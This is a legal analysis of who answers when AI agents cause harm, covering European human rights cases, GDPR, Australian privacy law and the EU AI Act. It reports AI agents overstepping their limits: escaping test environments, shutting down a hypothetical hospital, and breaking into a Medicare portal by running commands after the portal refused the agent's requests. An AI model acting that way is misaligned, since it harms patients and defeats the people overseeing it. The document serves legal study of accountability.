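When a life is at stake, two lines of cases matter most. The first comes from *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). Paul Paget-Lewis, a London schoolteacher, became fixated on a pupil named Ahmet Osman. He followed the boy, adopted his surname and was suspected of vandalising the family's home. In March 1988 he shot Ahmet's father dead and wounded Ahmet. The family argued that the police had missed several chances to stop him.

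Under the court's test, a state breaches the right to life if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual" and did not take reasonable measures within their powers. The court added that this must not place an impossible burden on the police. The family lost on the right to life because they could not point to a moment when the police should have known that Paget-Lewis was about to kill. They won on access to a court because English judges had dismissed their negligence claim against the police without examining the facts.

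*Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) concerned an explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, not a threat by one person against another. People had built homes beside the tip, and experts warned in a 1991 report that methane from the waste could explode. Nearly two years later it did, burying about ten homes and killing 39 people, including nine close relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız.

The court held that states must protect life in any dangerous activity, "whether public or not". They need rules on how such an activity is licensed, set up, run and supervised, and those rules must require the people in charge to take practical precautions. The public also needs information about the danger. It found that Turkey had breached the right to life by leaving people beside the tip, and again by its response to their deaths. Turkish courts had fined two mayors less than €10 each for neglecting their duties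 and then suspended the fines.

*Öneryıldız* suits AI accidents better than *Osman* does because the victims did not have to show that officials knew an explosion was imminent. States must also enforce their safety rules. In *Cevrioğlu v Turkey* (2016), a ten-year-old boy drowned in a water-filled hole at a private building site. Turkey had safety rules for such sites but lost the case because it had not inspected the sites effectively.

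### A death in a hospital

Suppose a British company is testing how well its AI agents can hack. In January 2027 one of them leaves the test environment, although nobody told it to, and shuts down the computers of an NHS hospital in Leeds. Blood results stop reaching the wards, and a patient called David dies before a doctor sees his results. His adult daughter, Nadia, believes the UK failed to protect his life.

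**Before the death.** Under *Osman*, Nadia would probably lose, because no official knew that this hospital was in danger. Her case would be much stronger if the company had warned the authorities on Monday that an agent was inside the hospital's network and they had done nothing until Wednesday. The *Osman* test should apply even though the case was about criminal acts and an agent cannot commit a crime, because the court has also applied it to prisoners at risk of suicide.

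Under *Öneryıldız*, she would first have to show that testing hacking agents is a dangerous activity. The government could answer that the incidents of 2026 exposed data but injured nobody. But it is well known that disabling a hospital's computers can kill. In 2025 an NHS trust in London confirmed that a patient had died during a criminal cyberattack on its pathology supplier, and that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to the death.

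Ministers would also struggle to deny that they knew agents could misbehave. In October 2026 the minister for AI told Parliament that the country must prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents "act beyond their instructions" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving agents, and said the government would consider how a pending cybersecurity bill could better protect essential services. Such statements could be evidence that the government knew of the risk, as the 1991 report was in *Öneryıldız*, though they also show that the government was taking some action.

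To argue that British law was adequate, the government could cite the cybersecurity duties of NHS hospitals and section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. That section makes it a crime for an employer to expose the public to health or safety risks that it could reasonably have avoided, and prosecutors do not have to prove intent.

Licensing and supervision are weaker. British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block them, according to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, a press release from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers. Developers cooperate with the AI Security Institute voluntarily. Nadia's lawyers would compare this with the building site that nobody had inspected.

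The Strasbourg court gives states a wide choice of means, especially on technical matters, so the UK would not have to license AI tests if it controlled the danger another way. The judges might also hesitate to condemn one country for lacking powers that few others have. But Nadia would not have to prove that better supervision would have saved her father. In *O'Keeffe v Ireland* (2014), which concerned sexual abuse in a church-run school, the court said it was enough that reasonable measures could have had a "real prospect" of changing the outcome. Her claim would be uncertain in January 2027, but a similar claim would get stronger the longer ministers acknowledged the danger without acquiring powers to supervise it.

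The state must also investigate the death, even if it could not have prevented it. The investigation must be prompt, independent and capable of establishing who was responsible. In *K.U. v Finland* (2008), the court faulted Finland because its law stopped the police from identifying a suspect who had used the internet anonymously. For an unintentional death, a civil claim can sometimes be enough, but *Öneryıldız* suggests that the state must be able to prosecute officials who fully realised the danger and ignored it.

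In England a coroner would hold an inquest and could order the company to hand over its logs. This matters because a report like the one outside researchers wrote about the Hugging Face intrusion would not satisfy the state's duty, however honest it was. OpenAI chose those researchers and the period they examined. But a coroner cannot decide whether the company is liable and cannot compel a developer in California.

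Nadia is also entitled to an effective remedy, but negligence law may not give her much. Under the Fatal Accidents Act 1976, an adult child can claim for lost financial support after a parent's death but receives no bereavement damages. The Human Rights Act 1998 can provide compensation for bereavement when a public body was at fault. In *Rabone v Pennine Care* (2012), the UK Supreme Court awarded £5,000 each to the parents of a young woman who had killed herself after an NHS hospital wrongly let her go home. They could not have claimed bereavement damages under the 1976 Act because she was an adult.

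But the Human Rights Act applies to public authorities, and section 6 excludes a failure to propose or pass legislation. If Nadia complains that Parliament never created a regulator with the power to stop the test, no British court can award her damages for that. She would have to go to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, and the state, not the company, would pay any award.

The location of the hospital also matters. If the same British agent had shut down a hospital in Lyon, the family could complain about France but probably not about the UK, even though the UK was better placed to supervise the developer. In *Duarte Agostinho v Portugal and Others* (2024), six young people living in Portugal complained about the greenhouse gas emissions of 33 countries. The court held that the applicants were within the jurisdiction of Portugal alone. A similar rule for AI would leave a serious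 gap, because an agent can act across borders within seconds.

### When a right applies directly against a company

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights goes further than the Convention in some disputes. It is addressed to the EU's institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that a few Charter rights also apply between private parties. For a right to apply this way, the dispute must fall within EU law and the right must be complete enough to apply without further legislation.

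| Case | Dispute | Right | Did it apply directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Egenberger* (2018) | A woman without a religion applied for a job that a Protestant organisation in Germany reserved for church members | Freedom from religious discrimination | Yes |
| *Bauer and Willmeroth* (2018) | A widow asked her late husband's employer to pay for the leave he had not taken | Paid annual leave | Yes |
| *Association de médiation sociale* (2014) | A French association and a trade union disagreed about staff representation | Information and consultation of workers | No, because the right depends on more detailed legislation |

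If a company's recruitment agent began rejecting Muslim applicants without being told to, a rejected applicant could rely on the Charter in a German court, and the judge would have to set aside any German rule that blocked her claim. The family of a patient in Lyon would find it much harder to rely on the right to life, because the Court of Justice has not held that it applies in this way, and the right alone does not specify what precautions a developer must take. For privacy, the EU has passed detailed legislation that binds companies, so people seldom need to rely on the Charter alone.

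Rights can also influence a private dispute indirectly. British courts, as public authorities, develop existing law with rights in mind. In *Campbell v MGN* (2004) the House of Lords adapted the law on confidential information to protect the model Naomi Campbell from a newspaper that had revealed her treatment for drug addiction. A year earlier, though, it had refused to create a general claim for invasion of privacy. A judge might therefore interpret negligence law more generously for a victim of an AI agent, but would probably not create a new kind of liability.

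In the United States, neither route helps a victim much. The Constitution does not bind private companies, with rare exceptions such as the ban on slavery, and it generally does not oblige the government to protect people from them. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers in Wisconsin had recorded signs for two years that a father was beating his small son. They left the boy at home, and a final beating caused permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the county had not violated his constitutional rights, since the state had neither injured him nor held him in custody. Those facts would make a strong *Osman* claim in Europe.

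Some federal appeals courts make an exception when officials created the danger, but leaving AI companies unregulated would hardly qualify. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN's Human Rights Committee interprets as requiring states to protect people from harm by private parties. But the Senate declared that people cannot enforce the covenant directly in American courts. An American family in Nadia's position would have to rely on a statute or ordinary negligence law.

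### What companies are expected to do

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights address companies directly. Harvard professor John Ruggie drafted them, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. Under the Principles, states have a duty to protect human rights, companies have a responsibility to respect them, and victims should have access to a remedy. The companies' responsibility applies everywhere, even where national law requires less.

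A company should adopt a human rights policy and carry out due diligence. Due diligence means identifying how its work could harm people's rights, acting on what it finds, checking whether the measures worked and telling the public. For an AI developer, due diligence would include asking, before a test, whom an agent could reach if it escaped.

A company's duties after a breach depend on its connection to the harm. If it caused or contributed to the harm, it should help remedy it. If it is connected only through a customer's use of its product, it should use its influence to stop the harm but need not provide the remedy itself. The developer in Nadia's case caused the harm, because it ran the agent. A developer that sold a model to a clinic would probably argue that it was only connected to the harm the clinic's agent did, though faulty training looks more like a contribution.

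No court or regulator enforces the Guiding Principles, and Ruggie deliberately created no new obligations in international law. A company that ignores the principles mostly risks its reputation. Some companies do employ human rights specialists, including Google, whose global head of human rights gave evidence to British parliamentarians in January 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, has similar guidelines and a complaints process, but the process ends in mediation or a public statement and cannot force a company to pay.

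Some laws have made parts of the principles compulsory. Since 2017, France has required its largest companies to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious human rights abuses, and victims can sue if they fail to do so. The EU passed a broader directive in 2024, but in December 2025 EU lawmakers agreed to limit it to far fewer companies and to drop its EU-wide rules on civil liability.

### The Framework Convention on AI

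In 2024 the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI. The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* covers the whole life of an AI system, from design to retirement. States that join must do four things that bear on Nadia's case:

- require suitable transparency and oversight (Article 8)
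- ensure accountability for harm to human rights (Article 9)
- make effective remedies available (Article 14)
- have risks identified, assessed and reduced, with testing before first use where appropriate (Article 16)

The article on remedies requires them only as far as a state's other international obligations already do, so it is weaker than it sounds. Its practical value is in providing evidence, because states must ensure that relevant information about AI systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented and given to the bodies entitled to see it. That could help a coroner who needs to know what an AI agent did. Article 16 also requires states to assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.

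The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state must declare whether it will apply the treaty's obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". This choice makes the treaty easier for countries with different systems to accept, but a government could try to comply through voluntary codes.

The treaty generally exempts research on unreleased systems unless testing could interfere with human rights, so it might well cover a hacking test connected to the internet. On this point it is broader than the EU's Product Liability Directive, which probably leaves out most research models.

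The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The UK, the United States and the EU all signed on the first day, in September 2024, but signing does not bind them to carry it out. A year later, no one had ratified it. The UK had still not ratified it by September 2026, according to Mondaq's account of the British parliamentary inquiry, *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Even in force, the treaty would have states report to one another rather than give individuals a court to complain to.

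### What the Joint Committee recommended

The Joint Committee on Human Rights began its inquiry into AI in July 2025. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions, including one in December 2025 on liability and accountability.

Not all the regulators who appeared in February 2026 wanted new laws. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, said AI's privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", Mondaq reports. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that the regulators asked for more money and closer cooperation. At least 13 British regulators deal with AI in some way, but none is dedicated to it. Witnesses described large models whose behaviour nobody can fully understand or predict, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*.

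The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026) concludes that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations are often less powerful and less able to spot a danger. The committee thinks that existing law does not target the companies that create the systems, and that responsibility should fall on whoever can best prevent the harm.

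This seems at odds with the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's finding that English law can largely cope without a special liability regime for AI, reported in Society for Computers & Law's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). But the Taskforce was asking who pays after an accident, while the committee was mainly concerned with preventing one. Under *Öneryıldız*, a state must address both.

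The committee wants an AI Bill that would require approval before anyone supplies or deploys a system with a high risk of harming human rights. Everyone in the supply chain would have to carry out due diligence suited to their role and the seriousness of the risk. Developers of powerful models would have to submit new ones to the AI Security Institute. A new regulator could keep dangerous systems off the market and order remedies in individual cases without exposing victims to prohibitive costs. The power to order remedies might be the most useful to someone like Nadia, because few people can afford to sue an AI company.

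*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Bill would also give full effect to the Framework Convention. That would largely settle how the treaty applies to companies in Britain. The committee asked ministers for a timetable for ratifying it.

The most drastic recommendation is to prohibit the development of very powerful AI systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those able "to evade effective human control". The ban's scope would depend on how Parliament defined such systems. A broad definition might cover models that already exist, since OpenAI's agents stayed outside their test environment for days in July, while a narrow one might not cover any system until it was too late for the ban to help. The committee would leave the details to a public consultation.

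The government had until 14 November to respond. Three days later, campaigners wrote to the Prime Minister to complain that it had not (Open Rights Group, *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation*, 2026). According to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, the government has since replied that it will keep the existing framework under review, without committing to an AI Bill, a statutory oversight body or legal powers for the AI Security Institute.

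Ministers had signalled this position in March, when Baroness Lloyd said in answer to a House of Lords question that the UK already complies with its human rights obligations, including through the Human Rights Act (Parallel Parliament, *Digital Technology*, 2026). That Act lets people challenge public bodies, but it does not give a regulator power to inspect a private company's tests.

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee are also pressing for such a power. On 18 November the committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including gaps in liability and redress. The committee wants a regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. That power could have mattered more in Nadia's case than approval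 before release, because the agent that shut down the hospital was still being tested.

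## Who answers when an AI system opens private records?

A regulator's power to pause a test would do little for people whose records an agent has already opened. Data-protection law may help them more, because it binds companies directly and often does not require proof that anyone meant harm. In the closest real case, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, in June 2026. The hardest privacy questions would arise only if the agent had read people's medical records, and nobody has shown that it did.

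### What the agent reached

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of official emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model by having it research public spending on medicine. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

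The portal gives researchers totals, such as how often doctors perform a procedure. When the portal refused some of the agent's requests, the agent found a way to send instructions through the public search page, without a password, and have the server carry them out. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

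In *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI told Information Age that the agent had accessed "aggregate health statistics and internal file names". It found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or passwords, and Services Australia told its minister the same. Both had reasons to play the incident down, but the claim is plausible because the portal was built for statistics. Health data can still be risky without names. In 2016 Australia's health department published Medicare billing records for about a tenth of the population without names, and University of Melbourne researchers showed they could identify some of the patients. However, aggregate statistics are much safer than individual records like these.

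The government's first account of the other websites was too reassuring. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the agent's visits to three of them "entirely normal", which is hard to reconcile with the failed attempt at the Institute. By 6 October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

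### Twelve weeks of silence

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal (early on 19 June in Australia) |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
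| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary inquiry |

OpenAI sent the email 29 days after documenting the incident. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* quotes the company as saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts". At the inquiry, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company should have given notice even with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours, which suggests that it could have given such notice here too.

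Services Australia also performed poorly. It missed the intrusion completely, and Kwon agreed that without OpenAI's email, nobody might have noticed. The portal was old, and CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the government told departments to urgently review the security of their outdated computers.

### What the investigations have produced

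Albanese's department, PM&C, led a rapid review. Under its *Terms of Reference*, the review's tasks included deciding whether existing offences and penalties were enough to deter such incidents. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the findings, apparently for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

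The recommendations include considering compulsory reporting with deadlines. They also include exploring an offence that would apply when a developer's model does harm and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). Unlike Britain's failure-to-prevent offences, this would not require a human to have committed a crime first. The government also plans a regulator that could impose large penalties, and intends to introduce legislation in 2027.

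OpenAI is unlikely to face punishment for the June incident. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, but nobody seems to have tested that claim. The same article reports that the federal police never opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A conviction would be difficult anyway because Australia's main unauthorised access offence, like Britain's, requires intent.

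No finding has been reported from the parliamentary inquiry or from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator. The OAIC may have nothing to rule on, because the Privacy Act 1988 protects information about people who are identified or reasonably identifiable, and the files apparently contained no such information.

### If the files had named patients

Suppose the portal had also held patients' claims, and the agent had opened one showing that a woman called Priya was receiving psychiatric treatment.

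**Services Australia** had to take reasonable steps to protect her information from unauthorised access. A public search page that lets strangers run commands on an old server looks like poor security, whether they are people or AI agents, though the break-in alone would not prove that the agency had failed in this duty. In 2025 the Federal Court ordered Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company, to pay A$5.8 million after hackers stole the data of more than 223,000 people. Part of the penalty was for weak security, and the rest for investigating and reporting the breach too slowly.

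Services Australia would also have had to notify Priya and the OAIC if the breach was likely to cause someone serious harm. An organisation that suspects such a breach has 30 days to assess it. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that a national audit found the agency had processed only 27 percent of confirmed breaches on time between July 2019 and June 2025.

The legal duty to notify falls on the organisation that holds the information, which in June was Services Australia, but the agency did not know about the breach. OpenAI knew from August but had no clear duty to tell anyone. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that notification was at their discretion.

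The Privacy Act's rules on collecting information might still apply to OpenAI, because they cover foreign companies that do business in Australia. A company normally needs consent to collect health information, and it must collect personal information lawfully and fairly. In 2021 the OAIC found that Clearview AI, an American company, had broken such rules by using software to gather images of Australians' faces from the internet. The regulator treated the software's collection as the company's own. Unlike Clearview, which wanted the images, OpenAI did not want Priya's record, so it could argue that it had collected nothing. That argument would be harder to maintain if the record was in its test logs.

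Priya could complain to the OAIC, which can order compensation for distress without proof that anyone intended the breach. In 2021 it ordered the Department of Home Affairs to compensate 1,297 asylum seekers whose details the department had published by accident. The amounts ranged from A$500 to more than A$20,000, depending on the harm. Her complaint against Services Australia would be fairly conventional, but one against OpenAI would depend on a new argument about what counts as collecting information.

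### Why the new privacy tort may not help

Since June 2025, Australians have also been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy without proving financial loss. Priya would have to show that OpenAI intruded on her seclusion or misused her information, that she could reasonably have expected privacy, that the invasion was serious, and that her privacy outweighed any competing public interest. Most of this would be easy to show because the records are psychiatric.

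Priya's claim is difficult because the invasion must have been intentional or reckless, and apparently nobody at OpenAI intended it. To show recklessness, Priya could argue that the company knew its models might ignore barriers, because its agents had been leaving their test environments since May. OpenAI would answer that those agents were supposed to be offline and were taking a hacking test, while this one had permission to browse and was looking up statistics.

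That answer would probably have been good enough for the June 2026 test. It would be much weaker for a similar test in 2027, because OpenAI now knows that a research task can end in a break-in. This tort gives companies an unfortunate incentive not to think about the risk, since a company that identifies it and carries on is more exposed to liability than one that never considers it.

OpenAI might also argue that no human ever read Priya's record. Australian courts have not settled whether a machine's reading alone is an intrusion. The argument would fail if an engineer opened the record while investigating, but the company could then say the engineer was trying to limit the damage. A claim against Services Australia would be no stronger, because weak security is usually carelessness, which the tort does not cover.

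### Who is the controller when nobody chose the processing?

Priya would fare better under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It puts most duties on the "controller", the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. Processing includes consulting a record by automated means, so Priya would not need to show that a human had looked at it.

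Suppose the portal belonged to a public health agency in Hamburg and Priya lived there. The agency would clearly be the controller of its own files. OpenAI would say that it never became a controller of the data its agent took, because nobody at the company decided to open patients' records.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in *Google Spain* (2014). Google's software gathered personal data from web pages without anyone at Google selecting it. The court's Advocate General, an independent adviser, thought Google was therefore not generally a controller. The court disagreed because Google had determined the purposes and means of running the search engine. OpenAI likewise chose the research task, the model, its access to the internet and the level of safeguards.

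Case C-683/21 (2023) also helps Priya. Lithuania's public health centre asked a company to develop a Covid-19 app but never finalised a contract, and the app was released to the public anyway. The court held that the centre could be a controller even though it had not agreed to the specific processing or to the app's release, unless it had expressly objected beforehand.

A court would probably call OpenAI a controller, although OpenAI has a reasonable reply to both cases. Handling personal data was an obvious part of a search engine and a Covid app, but nobody needs psychiatric records to answer a question about public spending. OpenAI could also point out that it had told its models not to break into computers, much as the Lithuanian centre could have objected to the app. But a general instruction is weaker than refusing to let a particular project go ahead. If OpenAI were not a controller,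 nobody would be responsible for the copying, and the court interprets "controller" broadly to avoid such gaps.

The argument matters less once the company finds the data. From August, OpenAI decided whether to keep the logs, who could read them and when to delete them. If the logs contained Priya's record, it would be hard to deny that OpenAI was the controller of that copy. She could then ask what the company held about her and demand deletion, which may matter more to her than damages.

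The GDPR may not cover a test that OpenAI runs in California. It covers processing in the context of a company's EU establishment. For a company without one, it covers processing related to offering goods or services to people in the EU or monitoring their behaviour there. The test does not offer Priya goods or services, and it does not set out to monitor her. OpenAI has an Irish company, and a court might find the testing closely enough linked to that company's business for the GDPR to apply, but that is uncertain. The GDPR would bind the Hamburg agency either way.

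### When the agent belongs to the clinic

A clinic whose AI agent copies its patients' files at night can less easily deny responsibility, because it holds the files, chose the agent and gave it access.

In case C-741/21 (2024), a German lawyer kept receiving marketing from juris, a legal database company, after he objected to it. The company blamed an employee who had not followed its instructions. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a controller avoids paying compensation if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. The Court of Justice held that blaming someone acting under the controller's authority is not enough, because the controller has to make sure its staff follow instructions.

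The reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to software, although the rules in that case refer to "persons" acting under the controller's authority. If a clinic must answer for an employee who can understand an instruction and choose to ignore it, the clinic should not be in a better position because it chose a tool that cannot be relied on to follow instructions. An employer may be able to avoid responsibility when an employee takes records for her own purposes, because she may become a controller herself, as the trial judge in the Morrisons case found that Andrew Skelton had. A clinic cannot make this argument about an AI agent, because only a person or an organisation can be a controller.

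After the ruling, a clinic could still try to defend itself by proving that it had met its obligations and that the damage would have happened anyway. Priya would have to prove actual damage, since the court held in the same case that breaking the GDPR is not enough by itself.

The clinic could also blame the company that runs the agent for it. A company that handles data on a controller's behalf is a "processor". In C-683/21 the court held that regulators can fine a controller for its processor's conduct, but only if the controller itself acted intentionally or negligently. They cannot fine the controller if the processor used the data for its own purposes, in a way incompatible with the controller's arrangements, or in a way the controller could not reasonably be taken to have accepted.

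This exception applies here only partly. The agent is not a processor, so the clinic cannot argue that its software had purposes of its own. If the developer runs the agent on its own servers, the clinic can argue that the developer's service handled the files in a way the clinic never accepted. The developer may reply that it had no purpose of its own, because the agent collected files as an accident of training. That might keep the developer from becoming a controller, but under Article 82 a processor is also liable for damage if it acts outside the controller's lawful instructions. Priya would therefore have a plausible claim against the developer without proving that it wanted her data. If the clinic runs the agent on its own computers and the developer never handles the files, the developer is probably not a processor, and she would have to rely on negligence or product liability.

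### The body whose system was entered

The ruling in C-340/21 (2023) fits the Hamburg agency's situation almost exactly. Hackers broke into Bulgaria's tax authority in 2019, and data on more than six million people appeared online. One of those people sued because she feared someone would misuse her data. The Court of Justice held that a break-in does not by itself show that security was inadequate, but the authority must prove that its measures were appropriate. It cannot escape liability merely because a third party caused the damage.

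The same reasoning applies when the intruder is an AI agent, so the agency could not defend itself by saying that one had broken in. It might argue that no reasonable body could have anticipated such an attack, but that would be hard to believe if the weakness was ordinary, and Kwon told the inquiry that the Australian breach was "not super-sophisticated".

The court also held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. This is harder to apply to Priya. A person whose tax data criminals have posted online has good reason to worry, but Priya's record might only have passed through a test log that nobody read. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), an electronics shop gave a customer's documents to a stranger and recovered them within half an hour, apparently unread. The court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not enough. OpenAI could try to show that it had deleted every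 copy, but Priya might reasonably hesitate to take its word, especially if it had stayed silent for a month.

Even successful claims may lead to small payouts. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that merely losing control of one's data can justify compensation, but suggested about €100 for people whose details strangers had collected from Facebook. Compensation should be higher for health records. Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, so the threat of one probably matters more to a large developer than these claims do.

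Under the GDPR, the agency must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the patients without undue delay. On the Australian timeline, an agency that became aware on 15 September would have had until 18 September to tell the regulator. The 29 days in which only OpenAI knew would not have counted against the agency.

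OpenAI's own duty is less clear. The 72-hour rule covers security breaches affecting data that a controller already handles, and in this case the agency's security failed. A regulator could argue that losing control of the agent was also a security failure at OpenAI. Under a separate rule, a controller that obtains a person's data from another source must normally tell that person within a month, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. That rule could help Priya, but lawmakers wrote it for companies that know what they have collected.

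### What the state owes patients

A public agency's weak security can also breach human rights law. In *I v Finland* (2008), a nurse with HIV was a patient at the public hospital where she worked. She suspected that colleagues had read her file, which staff throughout the hospital could open at the time. The hospital could not tell who had read it, because its system showed only the five most recent consultations and deleted them once the file returned to the archive. Finnish courts rejected her claim for lack of proof.

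The European Court of Human Rights found that Finland had breached her right to private life. Finland had a positive obligation to provide practical protection against unauthorised access, and a chance to claim damages afterwards was not enough. The Court also considered it unfair to make her prove something that only proper records could have shown. She received nearly €14,000 in compensation.

That judgment does not bind Australia, but in Europe it would be a strong precedent against a public hospital whose records an agent had opened. There, Priya could rely on the hospital's failure to restrict access or keep proper logs, without having to show that the state was responsible for the agent. If the hospital runs its own agents, it should probably give each one a separate login. Otherwise the logs may show only that a receptionist's account opened 4,000 files, and patients will have the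 same problem of proof as the nurse.

### Why Article 22 rarely applies

Article 22 of the GDPR, the provision people most often associate with AI, gives individuals a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice reads "decision" broadly. In *SCHUFA* (2023) it held that producing a credit score can count as a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend.

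An agent that opens and copies Priya's file has not made a decision about her, however serious the intrusion. Article 22 would become relevant if the clinic's agent used what it had read to make a decision about her, for instance by cancelling her appointment because it judged her unlikely to attend. She could then challenge the cancellation on that basis, but she would still need the rules on controllers, security and compensation for the copying.

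## What do AI-specific laws require before and after a loss of control?

Data-protection law covers AI agents because it covers almost everyone who handles personal data, but the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, and a few newer American state laws apply specifically to AI. They set out what companies must do before a system goes wrong and whom they must notify afterwards. The EU amended its Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, largely to give companies more time to comply.

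Two parts of the AI Act matter most here. One covers developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and already applies. The other covers AI systems that do sensitive jobs, such as choosing whom to hire, and most of it will apply from December 2027.

### Models with systemic risk

The strictest duties for general-purpose models concern "systemic risk". The amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale and significantly affects the EU market. This effect can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is this advanced if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

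A model's tendency to copy patient files could be a systemic risk if thousands of clinics used that model, but a single clinic's agent copying one patient's file would not be.

Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale and use. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. These duties apply regardless of what the developer wanted the model to do, so they can cover acts that nobody asked for.

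A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, fills in the details. Developers who don't sign it must show the AI Office another adequate way of complying. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control in roughly the usual way and lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test whether the model stays within that limit, and withhold it if it does not.

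After a serious incident, the developer's deadline for a first report to the AI Office depends on what the model led to.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

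The five-day category covers break-ins, which the Act's own definition of a serious incident does not mention. An agent that only read a company's internal files might have caused none of the harms the definition lists.

If the Medicare incident had happened in Europe and counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to report it under the Code within five days of documenting it, by 17 August at the latest. It told Services Australia more than three weeks after that date. But the Code requires a report to the AI Office, not to the organisation whose computers the agent entered. The deadline also runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly gets more time.

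### High-risk systems

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. According to Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. In the recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council explain that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

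Whether a system is high-risk under the Act depends mainly on what its provider intends it to do. If a public hospital in Ghent buys an agent in 2028 to rank emergency patients by urgency, that agent would be high-risk because the Act lists emergency triage among the sensitive uses. The clinic's appointment agent probably would not be, even if it can open the same kind of files.

The 2026 amendment also tied the definition of "safety function" to the provider's intentions. AI that serves as a safety component in certain products can be high-risk, and a component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce danger. But a component whose malfunction would endanger people still counts as a safety component, so a provider cannot avoid the rules just by describing it as a convenience.

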